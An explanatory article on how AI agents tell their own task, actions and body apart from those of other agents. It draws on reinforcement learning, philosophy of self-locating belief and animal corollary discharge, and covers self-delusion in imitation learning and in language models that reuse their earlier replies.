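# How artificial agents represent their own task as distinct from tasks they observe

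## What does it mean for an agent to represent a task as its own?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response, usually in pursuit of a goal. Few agents work alone. A warehouse robot shares the floor with other robots, and a language model, a program trained to continue text, learns from what people wrote for their own purposes. To act well, such an agent has to carry out its own task and treat other agents' tasks as information. Its own task is the goal, reward or instruction that scores or directs its behaviour. An observed task is a goal that it sees another agent pursue, live or in recorded data.

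If two identical robots share a room, and one has to fetch a red block and the other a blue one, a complete description of the room would list both robots and both errands but would not mark either errand as "mine". A self-tag is any signal, given by a designer or learned by the agent, that marks a body, an action, a message or a goal as the agent's own. It implies nothing about consciousness. In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis recast an old philosophical puzzle about the self as a problem for a robot so that they could set consciousness aside.

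### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual setup. At each time step, the red-block robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a set of motor commands. Its policy, written π, is the rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed so far. The reward is a number that scores each step. In this task, it is 1 when the red block reaches the bin and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the task, from a starting position to an end point such as delivery.

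The robot aims to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Designers often multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so that the robot gets more reward for finishing sooner. With γ = 0.99, a delivery after 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and a delivery after 17 steps is worth about 0.84.

The camera shows only what is in front of the robot, and two doorways may look alike. This is partial observability: the observation does not reveal the full state of the world. The robot therefore keeps an internal state z and updates it at every step:

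z(t+1) = SU(z(t), a(t), o(t+1))

SU is the update rule, a(t) is the action the robot has just taken, and o(t+1) is the observation that follows. This formula already separates self from other, because the robot's own action is a separate input, while the other robot's movements can enter only as part of the observation.

In the simplest setting, the reward defines a fixed goal. Murphy also describes goal-conditioned policies, written π(a | s, g), which take the goal g as an input alongside the state s. One such policy could fetch either block, and the value of g then makes fetching the red one the robot's own task.

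### Body, role and goal

"Own task" covers three pieces of knowledge that can come apart.

One is the body, or more generally the output channel, which is whatever moves when the agent acts. If the robot sees the room through a camera on the ceiling, it has to find out which of two identical shapes its commands move. Even a view from the robot's own position may not show it everything it needs to know about its body. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) describes a test in which an agent in a simulated room never sees its own body directly. The agent must infer its body's colour from a reflection and use that colour to choose a cube.

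Agents can also differ in their roles. Suppose the room has a heavy door, so one robot must hold it open while the other carries blocks through, and both earn the same reward once both blocks are in the bin. These robots have the same goal but different roles. In the original example, both robots are fetchers and differ only in their goals, meaning what each is scored on.

A robot can be wrong about its body, its role or its goal, and each mistake leads to different behavior. A robot that is wrong about its body sends commands and watches the wrong gripper. If the robot that should carry blocks mistakes itself for the door-holder, both robots end up holding the door. A robot that is wrong about its goal may carry out every step correctly but deliver the wrong block. Any of these mistakes can lower the score, so an experiment that reports only scores can't show which one occurred.

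### Why the textbook case never raises the question

In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. Under this rule, motors, joints and sensors usually fall outside the agent. So does the computation of the reward, because it defines the task. The designer fixes the boundary between agent and environment by choosing the states, actions and rewards.

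The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It observes whether its battery is high or low and chooses whether to search, wait or recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out. If a second can-collecting robot worked in the same office, the first would detect it only as a change in how many cans a search turns up. The first robot never receives the second robot's reward, so it has no reason to take over the second robot's task.

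*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from histories that end in an observation to probabilities over actions, and an environment as a function from histories that end in an action to probabilities over observations. Swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so only the labels on the interface determine which side is the agent.

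*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents to show the assumptions behind this arrangement. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her own choice is a fact about that world. The world may also contain copies of her, in which case she no longer has clearly defined input and output channels. Whether she controls one copy or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

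Much less exotic settings also leave gaps that the wiring does not fill:

- One network may drive several agents. Engineers often use a single set of weights for a whole team, a practice known as parameter sharing. A policy is a function, so if both robots feed it the same ceiling image and nothing else, it returns the same probabilities over actions for both. Something in the input has to differ.
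- The view may be third-person. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, had eight language-based reasoning models play grid games from text that gave objects' colours and positions but hid their names. A player has to work out which coloured object its commands move.
- The training data may be recordings of others. In a log of block-fetching, someone else's policy chose the actions and someone else's goal directed them. A recorded action is also evidence of what the demonstrator knew, whereas the agent's own action is an intervention, which it sets itself and which carries no such evidence.
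- The input may mix many sources. A chat model can receive its developer's instructions, a user's message, a web page and its own earlier replies as one stream of text. Markers in the text separate the speakers. Whether the model also keeps an internal mark for its own messages, a self-index, is a matter for experiment.

### What a complete map leaves out

Philosophers had identified what was missing by the 1970s. The best-known example comes from John Perry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives it in full. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised he was that shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

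Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He then came to believe "I am making a mess", and he argued that no description can replace the "I". He could have believed that the only bearded man in the shop was making a mess and kept chasing that man, without realizing that he was that man. If he had forgotten his own name, even believing "John Perry is making a mess" would not have stopped him. Every other customer could have held either of these beliefs about him without checking their own cart.

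The entry compares this kind of ignorance to having a finished map with no "you are here" arrow. The arrow adds indexical information, which is knowledge of which thing in the world is oneself, here or now, beyond knowledge of what the world contains. The philosopher David Lewis imagined an extreme case in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each would learn something by finding out, even though he already knows every fact about the world.

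Another of Perry's examples bears more directly on artificial agents, because nobody in it lacks information. A bear attacks one of two hikers, and both hikers believe exactly the same things about who is under attack. The one being attacked curls into a ball and the other runs for help, and both are right to do so. Similarly, if the two robots have the same perfect map of the room, with both errands written on it, they should still head for different blocks, and a better map would not help either of them choose.

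### Why a planner needs a tagged object

Anderson and Perlis turn Perry's story into an engineering argument. Their robot, JP-B4, sees oil on the floor. It stores facts about named objects and two rules: anything that leaks oil needs repair, and anything that needs repair must get to the repair shop. It follows the second rule by finding the object, grabbing it and towing it. If the robot now stores the sentence "I am leaking oil", it will search the building for an object named "I" and report that it cannot find one.

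So the word "I" is neither sufficient nor necessary for self-representation. If the programmers change the routine so that the name "JP-B4" triggers driving to the shop rather than towing, then "JP-B4 is leaking oil" produces the right behaviour with no "I" anywhere in memory. Anderson and Perlis conclude that a symbol counts as a self-representation for a robot when the robot represents things with it, it stands for that robot, and any action the robot directs at the symbol in fact affects the robot itself. The last condition matters most. It rules out "the only bearded philosopher in the market" as a self-representation for Perry, even though the phrase stood for him.

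The same tagging has to cover other agents' beliefs. Anderson and Perlis imagine rescue robots with direct access to one another's memories. One has recorded that a train is rushing at it, and another that it must keep still to avoid a tiger. Without a record of whose belief is whose, the first robot may stand still in front of the train. Goals have to be tagged in the same way, so the red-block robot must store "fetch the blue block" as the other robot's goal.

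A robot needs some way to file information about itself under the right symbol. Explaining this by inference alone threatens a regress, because a robot that infers "I am the one with the dented arm" must already be able to represent itself as "I". Anderson and Perlis answer that the first link between the robot and its symbol is built in. Engineers can place the robot at the origin of the coordinates in which it locates what it sees, and file whatever object contains the origin under "JP-B4". If the camera can move, the robot must also use joint sensors to track where the camera points. These sensors measure only the robot's own body, so it doesn't have to work out whose arm a reading describes.

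The argument looks sound for a planner that reasons over a list of objects seen from outside, but it does not cover every agent. A policy that maps images from a forward-facing camera directly to motor commands has no such list and needs no self-tag, because its viewpoint and its connections to the motors already determine which body is its own. Researchers therefore have to examine a particular trained network to find out whether it contains a self-tag.

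### Corollary discharge

Animals have a well-studied mechanism for the bodily part of the problem, which is separating sensations caused by their own movements from those with an outside cause. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes how a signal derived from the motor command, the corollary discharge, travels to sensory regions with a prediction of what the movement will feel or sound like. In the paper's account of speech, a sound that matches the prediction evokes a weaker response, and the brain in effect tags it as self-generated. If the sound doesn't match, the brain passes the mismatch on as an error. People with schizophrenia show less of this dampening, which may help explain why some of them attribute their own sensations to others.

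Crickets provide the clearest evidence. A male's song exceeds 100 decibels at the source, loud enough to desensitise his own hearing. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how the biologists James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig discovered what protects it. Auditory neurons fired less while a cricket sang than when a resting cricket heard 100-decibel pulses. Poulet and Hedwig then removed one forewing, so that the cricket made the singing movements without producing sound, and the neurons were still inhibited in time with the wing. Next they cut the nerves that carried commands to the wings and feedback from them. The inhibition continued in step with the motor rhythm, which left the command itself as the cause. Finally, they traced the inhibition to a single nerve cell. Activating it suppressed the auditory neurons, and silencing it removed the inhibition.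 *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* (Schöneich and Hedwig, 2014) notes that singing males also ignore the air currents from their own wings but still respond to wind from outside.

The familiar human example is that people cannot tickle themselves. The philosophical paper *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes a machine that the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues built to find out why. Its strokes tickled least when people moved the device themselves and most when another person did. They tickled an intermediate amount when the subject's hand moved passively with the device, so both the command to move and the feeling of the moving hand seem to reduce the tickle. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021) point out in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch* that predictability alone does not explain the effect,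 since a touch from someone else still tickles when one sees it coming.

The prediction also adapts. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, people moved one robot arm while a second copied the movement on their forearm, either immediately or after 150 milliseconds. After exposure to the delay, they were less likely than before to pick the delayed touch as the more ticklish.

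The evidence from tickling is weaker than the evidence from the cricket. According to Kilteni (2025), in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, 315 of 322 people felt their own touch as weaker than the same touch from outside, but the brain-imaging studies behind the standard explanation used taps or light strokes rather than tickling that makes people laugh. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* reports that when people touched themselves while someone else tickled them, the other person's tickling felt weaker too. This fits the standard explanation poorly, because a precise prediction of one's own touch should not weaken someone else's. Some of the effect may therefore come from a broader inhibition that does not distinguish self from other.

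## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own actions like actions it has watched?

Corollary discharge keeps a cricket from treating its own song as an outside sound. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues argue in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that an agent that has learned from recordings needs a similar correction for its own actions. A demonstrator's actions can be evidence of hidden knowledge, but an agent that reads its own actions the same way comes to believe things it never found out, an error called self-delusion.

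Suppose a robot that may have to fetch a red or a blue block learned from logs of human workers. The workers were told over a headset which block to fetch, but the logs left out these instructions. In the logs, every worker who turned left had been told to fetch the red block. If the robot turns left at random and treats that turn like one it has watched, it will conclude that its own task is to fetch the red block.

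### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. The number of the prize box, θ, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert knows θ and always opens the prize box, so the expert's action a equals θ. The outcome o is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. A learner watches many rounds and sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but never sees θ.

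As a spectator, the learner does well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 when the prize is in box 1 and with probability 0 when the prize is in box 2. The learner predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the learner takes the expert's place. Its model of the expert opens each box half the time, so the learner picks at random, say box 1. If it feeds this action into the same formula, it gets the same answer, that box 1 certainly holds the prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have been just as certain about box 2. The true probability that the chosen box holds the prize is ½. More recordings would not help, because the formula already describes the expert perfectly.

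The trouble lies in what caused the action. In the recordings, θ influences both the expert's choice and the outcome, which makes it a hidden confounder: an unseen variable that affects an action and also its result. When the learner picks at random, θ no longer has any influence on the choice. The do-operator expresses this. Writing do(a) means that the agent set the action itself, so the action has some probability q that is the same whatever θ is. Then q cancels:

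P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

To predict the outcome, the learner averages over both positions of the prize, using this unchanged belief:

P(o = +1 | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The learner still reasons from its action to the consequences, since opening box 1 reveals what is inside. It only stops inferring from the action what would have caused the expert to take it.

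Ortega and colleagues stress that this depends on the causal order. Suppose a host waits for the choice and then puts the prize in the chosen box. Opening box 1 would then make θ equal 1, and the agent would be right to be certain of it. Both arrangements produce identical recordings, so the learner needs causal knowledge that the recordings do not contain. Some decision theorists hold that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose, but the two-box game does not test that view, because no such agent decides where the prize goes.

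The expert does not have to be perfect. With an expert who opens the right box nine times in ten, the spectator's calculation is

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9

The learner should expect a prize with probability 0.9 after watching the expert open box 1, but only 0.5 after opening box 1 itself. If it treats its own action like the expert's, it expects 0.9 in both cases. This overestimate of 0.4 equals the expert's advantage over guessing, so the error is larger when the learner has learned from a better-informed expert.

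### Many rounds

In this game a look inside the box settles the matter. Most tasks give weaker feedback over many steps, and false evidence can then pile up. Ortega and colleagues' rule for such tasks is to condition on every past observation and intervene on every past action. The agent draws its next action from

P(a(t+1) | do(a(1)), …, do(a(t)), o(1), …, o(t))

If the hidden task θ stays the same throughout, the agent's belief about it is proportional to

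P(θ) × P(o(1) | θ, a(1)) × … × P(o(t) | θ, a(1), o(1), …, a(t))

For each action, a spectator's belief would include one more factor, the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken that action. Intervening on the actions drops those factors.

To choose its next move, the agent averages the expert's behaviour over all values of θ, weighted by this belief. It gets the same distribution of actions by drawing a single θ at random from its belief and doing what the expert would do if that θ were true. This is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among uncertain options. Here it follows from the causal argument, though it is often presented as a useful heuristic. The agent's behaviour converges to the expert's under broad conditions. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues note in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) that it need not converge as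 fast as possible, since finding θ quickly may take deliberate exploration.

Ortega and colleagues' only experiment simulates a slot machine with five arms. Arm 1 is the best and pays out with probability 0.75, while each of the others pays out with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator knew these probabilities but not which arm was best. It played three runs of twenty rounds with each way of treating its past actions. When it treated them as evidence, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times in one run and collected five rewards, spent most of another run on arm 2, and found arm 1 in the third. When it treated them as interventions, it tried several arms in all three runs and ended up mostly on arm 1.

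Three runs are a small sample, but the arithmetic shows why an imitator gets stuck when it treats its own pulls as evidence of which arm is best. Each time it pulls arm 3, the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any one other arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull brings no reward, those odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3. An unrewarded pull therefore still doubles the odds, and the imitator can lose round after round while growing more confident in arm 3. When it treats its pulls as interventions, it updates only on the outcomes, so a reward triples the odds and a miss cuts them to a third.

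### When the distinction disappears

If the agent can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction:

P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a))

If the logs of block-fetching included the headset audio, the robot would learn nothing new from a left turn. The input doesn't have to name the task outright. In the unfinished technical note *How to translate third-person into first-person?* (2024), Ortega says that the distinction between an agent's own actions and observed ones disappears when the visible context determines θ. This condition holds when the demonstrator acts optimally on a fully visible state. It usually fails when the demonstrator sees only part of the world, because the demonstrator then acts on beliefs that the learner cannot see.

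Vuorio and colleagues point out that the error is small when the environment's responses reveal θ more clearly than the expert's actions do. It is large when the expert behaves predictably and the environment is noisy. Researchers who clone an expert in a fully observable simulator with little noise may therefore never encounter the problem.

### Teaching a network the difference

A neural network trained to predict the next symbol has no do-operator. Ortega and colleagues propose to teach it the difference through the training signal. They train a network with memory on many tasks. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws a hidden θ and shows it to an expert but not to the network. Each round then has four steps:

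1. The network gives a probability to every action and draws its own action from them.
2. The expert, who has seen the same history, names the action it would have taken. The network's error is −log of the probability it gave to that action.
3. The trainer discards the expert's action. The network's own action goes into its memory and into the environment.
4. The network predicts the next observation, the environment produces one, and the error is −log of the probability the network gave to it.

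Step 2 supplies the counterfactual signal, which is about an action nobody took, and step 4 supplies the factual signal. The trainer also uses a stop-gradient, which blocks the learning signal from passing back through the sampled action.

The method works because the network sampled every action in its history without access to θ. Across thousands of episodes, those actions are useless as evidence about θ, so a network that minimizes its error learns not to treat them as evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that, at the minimum error, the network's prediction from the plain history equals the expert's action probabilities with all past actions treated as interventions. The proof assumes the network is flexible enough to represent that solution.

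The procedure resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels the situations a student gets into. DAgger was meant to keep small mistakes from leading the student into situations missing from the recordings. A student that predicts the expert exactly gains little from this protection, but it can still delude itself by treating its own actions like the expert's, no matter how large the network and the dataset are.

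A network that handles dialogue has to learn two versions of every word, one as an observation when the user produces it and one as an intervention when the model does. Three symbols with two possible values each then have 64 possible histories instead of 8, because either party could have produced each symbol. Chat models are commonly scored only on the assistant's replies, a practice called loss masking, but this doesn't by itself stop a model from treating its own earlier words as evidence. If informed people wrote the replies in the training data, earlier replies are still evidence of what their writers knew.

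Real networks may not do the intended calculation. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is a network trained to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards. Someone who knows the best action supplies the labels, and the recorded actions may be random, so the set-up is close to counterfactual teaching. In theory, such a network should perform posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that the action probabilities of a large model of this kind narrowed as the record grew. This is consistent with posterior sampling but only weak evidence for it, since the imitator that got stuck on arm 3 also grew more certain over time.

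Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, ran stricter tests on slot-machine problems. A posterior sampler's choices should not depend on the order of past pulls, but reordering them systematically changed the network's choices. Simulating its own future should not shift a posterior sampler's choices on average either, and two variants of the network also failed this test, even where their scores closely tracked Thompson sampling. The failures show that a network can score like a Thompson sampler without being one, though they don't show self-delusion in particular.

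### From third-person to first-person experience

Ortega's note treats the same problem as one of translation. The learner sees outcomes y change when a demonstrator chooses x, and wants to know what will happen when it chooses x itself. The demonstrator's results follow

P(y | x) = Σ P(θ) × P(y | x, θ) × R(x, θ), where R(x, θ) = P(x, θ) / [P(x) × P(θ)]

and the sum runs over all values of θ. R measures how strongly the choice is tied to the hidden knowledge. With the expert who is right nine times in ten, R is 1.8 when the chosen box holds the prize and 0.2 when it does not, which gives ½ × 1 × 1.8 + ½ × 0 × 0.2 = 0.9. To translate this into first-person experience, the learner sets R to 1 everywhere and gets 0.5. It then chooses by the demonstrator's average behaviour, sees what happens, and updates its belief about θ from the result alone.

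All this assumes that the learner already knows how θ, x and y are related, and Ortega considers how it could find out. If the visible context fixes θ, watching is as good as acting and ordinary imitation is safe. The learner can also find out by acting while a teacher corrects its actions. For example, a student driver brakes, feels what the car does, and then hears from the instructor that steering would have been better. The student learns the effects of actions from driving, where the student chose the actions, and learns what an expert would do from the instructor's correction. Ortega says the learner must keep these two kinds of learning separate, so that only the instructor's corrections shape the policy. The training procedure uses a stop-gradient to keep them separate.

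Learning from recorded demonstrations is the hard case, which Ortega and colleagues left unsolved in 2021. If a recording starts with box 1 and the learner picks box 2, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The trainer can't switch to another recording that starts with box 2, because the hidden θ behind it may be different. Even a dataset with every possible sequence would not solve this. Ortega's note suggests that the learner invent an explanation ψ for each demonstration, to stand in for the θ it can't see, and refine ψ until it accounts for both the choices and their results.

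Vuorio and colleagues built something close to this, using some first-hand experience. They first confirmed that the error arises in trained networks. On the five-armed machine, a network with memory that cloned the expert closely matched the theory's deluded imitator. They then tried three simulated control tasks: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a target speed, and a four-legged robot with a goal position. In each task, the expert knew the hidden fact and the imitator did not. Plain cloning did much worse than an otherwise identical imitator that was told the hidden fact. DAgger, which has constant access to the expert, quickly approached the informed imitator's performance on all three tasks.

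Their own method doesn't require asking the expert questions. The agent explores the environment and trains one network to guess the hidden fact from how the environment responds. Since the exploring agent never knew the fact, its actions can't reveal it. The guessing network then labels the expert's recordings, and a second network learns what the expert does given each guess. This method matched DAgger on two tasks and came close on the third, the four-legged robot. The experiments show that the problem is real and can be fixed, but not how common it is, because Vuorio and colleagues added noise to the environments to make the expert's actions the better clue. The method also assumes that the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole episode.

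Some hidden variables are unknown to the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these from variables that only the expert can observe. An imitator should try to infer what the expert knew, but filter out disturbances that merely made states and actions vary together. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the same framework and infers the expert's knowledge from the episode's history.

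### Retraining on one's own results

An agent can also learn about its own situation by seeing how its own attempts turn out. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a padlock made of 15 switches. Ten positions of the code stayed the same in every game, and five changed. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It learned that the lock opens whenever a player finishes flipping switches. When it played by itself, it guessed the five positions that changed and still predicted that the lock would open.

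Douglas and colleagues then retrained the network on its own games, with failed attempts marked as failures. The gap between its predicted and actual chances of success fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773 on their measure, but its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The network had learned to account for its lack of information about the last five positions, which is the most it could learn without seeing the code.

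Douglas and colleagues also describe a version of the error that concerns the agent's future actions. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses diamonds or hearts each time. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, choosing hearts in the first round wins half the time regardless of later choices, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with hearts. A network that copies those winners therefore tends to start with hearts, even though it would win for certain if it started with diamonds, because it would then choose diamonds in the next two rounds. It treats its own future moves as if a random player were going to make them. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining such an agent on its own successes leads to an optimal policy in the limit. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining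 raised the first player's average score from 0.71 to 0.83.

### Do large language models still make the error?

Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that goes back to saying cheeseburgers are on the menu each time a customer corrects it. Douglas and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a model has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". That guess then becomes part of the model's input. In human writing, a stated name usually means the writer checked it, so the model goes on to treat Maxwell as the author.

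Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found behaviour consistent with this. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave language models a short record of a slot-machine game, with the last action repeated up to 100 times. The models tended to choose the repeated action even when the record contained a better one, much like the imitator stuck on arm 3. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

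In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the models' earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even for models with over 200 billion parameters that were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. Someone who reads a long series of wrong sums is right to predict another, but an agent has no reason to produce one just because its earlier sums were wrong. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for success at the task, or that they avoid the problem because they work out each turn afresh.

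Ordinary conversations contain similar errors. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations and found that an earlier assistant reply had caused an error in 14.3% of the replies. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method instead, and the new code included a setting that belonged only to the first. To check whether input length alone caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 errors they retested disappeared.

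This control rules out length as the cause. But using unrelated text also removed the material the model could have copied, so the control does not show that the model trusted the earlier replies *because* they were its own. In fact, those replies came from the original chat logs and only carried the assistant's role label. To isolate self-delusion, an experimenter would have to compare the effect of the same mistaken sentence in the assistant's message and in someone else's. None of these three experiments does that, so a general tendency to copy whatever is in the input could also explain the results.

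*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a sharper test. After the full problem, an inserted assistant message gives a wrong number and claims it came from a "checked calculation". The user then asks for the final answer. Because the model can see the whole task, it doesn't need its earlier reply as a clue to what the task is. Some trust in that reply could still be reasonable, because a model's earlier answer may rest on a calculation that is no longer in view, whereas the guess in the two-box game was random.

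A model also needs some way to recognize its own words before it can discount them. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat-trained models continued their own text with more confidence than text by other models, while a base model, trained only to predict text, did not. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model disowned a word inserted into its reply, but accepted it if researchers had planted the matching concept in its earlier internal activity. So some models have some way to tag their own words. Neither result shows that a model uses this tag to stop treating its own words as evidence, and the greater confidence in continuing its own text could even be a symptom of self-delusion.

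### Removing the history, or adding a teacher

The simplest remedy is to delete the model's earlier replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that, when a user reveals a task bit by bit, a model is on average less likely to answer correctly if it sees both sides of the conversation than if it sees only the user's messages. Huang and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy on school mathematics problems by leaving out the assistant's replies. In everyday conversations, deleting them made answers somewhat worse, since users often refer back to what the assistant said. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary worked better than deleting it, and often better than keeping the full history.

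Another approach has a model learn from a copy of itself that has seen the solution, so the teacher again knows something the student doesn't. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such a teacher rescued 77% of a small model's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the model alone. But because the student can't see the solution, it can only learn the average of what the teacher would do across all the solutions the teacher might have seen, which can leave the student less certain than before. The teacher also stops hesitating because it knows the answer, so it never demonstrates how to find it. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the method has lowered the scores of reasoning models by up to 17%.

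*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher of this kind may teach nothing at all. The task is to write a string of all ones or all zeros. The teacher has a hidden bit and always writes it, so it never fails. The student starts by writing random bits, and at each position the teacher tells it what the hidden bit is. Because the student's own earlier bits are unrelated to the hidden one, its best prediction remains a coin flip.

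A student that cloned the teacher's finished strings would succeed every time. It would pick the first bit at random, treat it as evidence of the hidden bit, and keep repeating it. This is the same mistaken inference as in the two-box game, but here it produces the right behaviour because any bit works as long as the student repeats it. A language model faces both situations. If it names the heroine of its story Maria, it should keep calling her Maria, because its own choice made that her name. But if it guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper, the guess doesn't affect who actually wrote it.

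## How does an agent find out which body and which events are its own?

An agent that treats its actions as interventions learns nothing from having chosen them, but it can learn a lot from what happens next. If it presses an arrow key and one figure on the screen moves in that direction, it probably controls that figure. This dependence of an event on an action is called a contingency. An agent can use contingencies to find its own body and to work out which later events it caused.

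### Ruling out impostors

Suppose a screen shows four identical squares. One obeys the player's arrow keys. Each time the player presses a key, each of the other three moves up, down, left or right at random. Any square that moves the wrong way can't be the player's. An impostor matches a key press by luck with probability 1/4, so the expected number of impostors that still match after n presses is

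3 × (1/4)ⁿ

With three impostors, the expected number remaining is 0.75 after one press, 0.19 after two and 0.05 after three. Each press removes about three quarters of those that remain, so a larger starting number requires few extra presses. Getting the expected number below 0.01 takes five presses with three impostors and seven with a hundred.

If the controls are unreliable, the player has to weigh the evidence instead of ruling out any square that fails to match the key. Suppose the player's own square follows the key nine times in ten and otherwise moves in one of the three wrong directions. Each time a square matches the key, the odds that it is the player's are multiplied by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Each mismatch divides those odds by 7.5, so it takes two matches to make up for one mismatch.

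The player also has to vary the keys, because a player who only presses "right" cannot rule out an impostor that happens to drift to the right. Random key presses solve this because nothing else on the screen can be correlated with them in advance, so whatever matches a long random sequence must be responding to it. Random choices carried no evidence in the two-box game for the same reason.

The things that move with the keys may include more than the player's body, such as a shadow, a mirror image, or a second character programmed to copy the first. An agent can use contingency to identify what it controls, but it needs another cue, such as a delay or a difference in position, to tell its body from the things that follow it.

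### People and machines in self-finding games

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues propose that a minimal self is a representation of one's body at a place and time, with a tag that marks this body as the one taking actions. They call finding this body self-orienting, and point out that an agent has to keep doing it. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), 124 people played simple video games in which any of several figures could be the player's own. To play well, they had to work out which figure was theirs, and they did so almost optimally. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train neural networks by trial and error and can master much more complex video games, were far from optimal.

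A likely reason is that most video games never require an agent to search for the figure it controls. If the player's figure looks the same in every game, a network can learn over many episodes to respond to that figure without testing which one it controls. People also bring years of experience with cursors and game characters, while these algorithms usually start with none, so the comparison reflects prior knowledge as much as self-orienting.

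*Reverse-engineering the centered self* treats an agent's search for which body and events are its own as a choice between problems. In the standard mathematical model of an agent under partial observability, the modeller decides in advance whose problem the agent is solving. The paper's agents first choose a representation of themselves and their world, then plan from within it. In two sets of "centering games", these agents reproduced features of human play that other models did not, especially how hard people find it to search through the possible representations.

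The machine results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Botos and colleagues compared older and newer agents on grid games in which the player has to discover which coloured object it moves. They measured the distance between each agent's distribution of steps to a first win on a level and people's distribution, with 0 meaning that the two are identical. Two deep reinforcement learning agents scored 3.07 and 3.22, because they needed far more experience than people. The eight reasoning models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. The best of them solved 65% of the levels, against 75% for people, who played under somewhat different rules.

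Botos and colleagues also found seven programming errors in the deep reinforcement learning agent from an earlier study of the same games. One error restricted random exploration to two actions, even in games with six. An agent that never tries most of its keys is unlikely to discover what they move. The repaired agent, tuned separately for each game, was still far behind people, so the gap was real, but the errors are a reason to be cautious about the exact size of such gaps. Because the games also require planning, timing and rule-learning, none of these scores measures self-finding alone.

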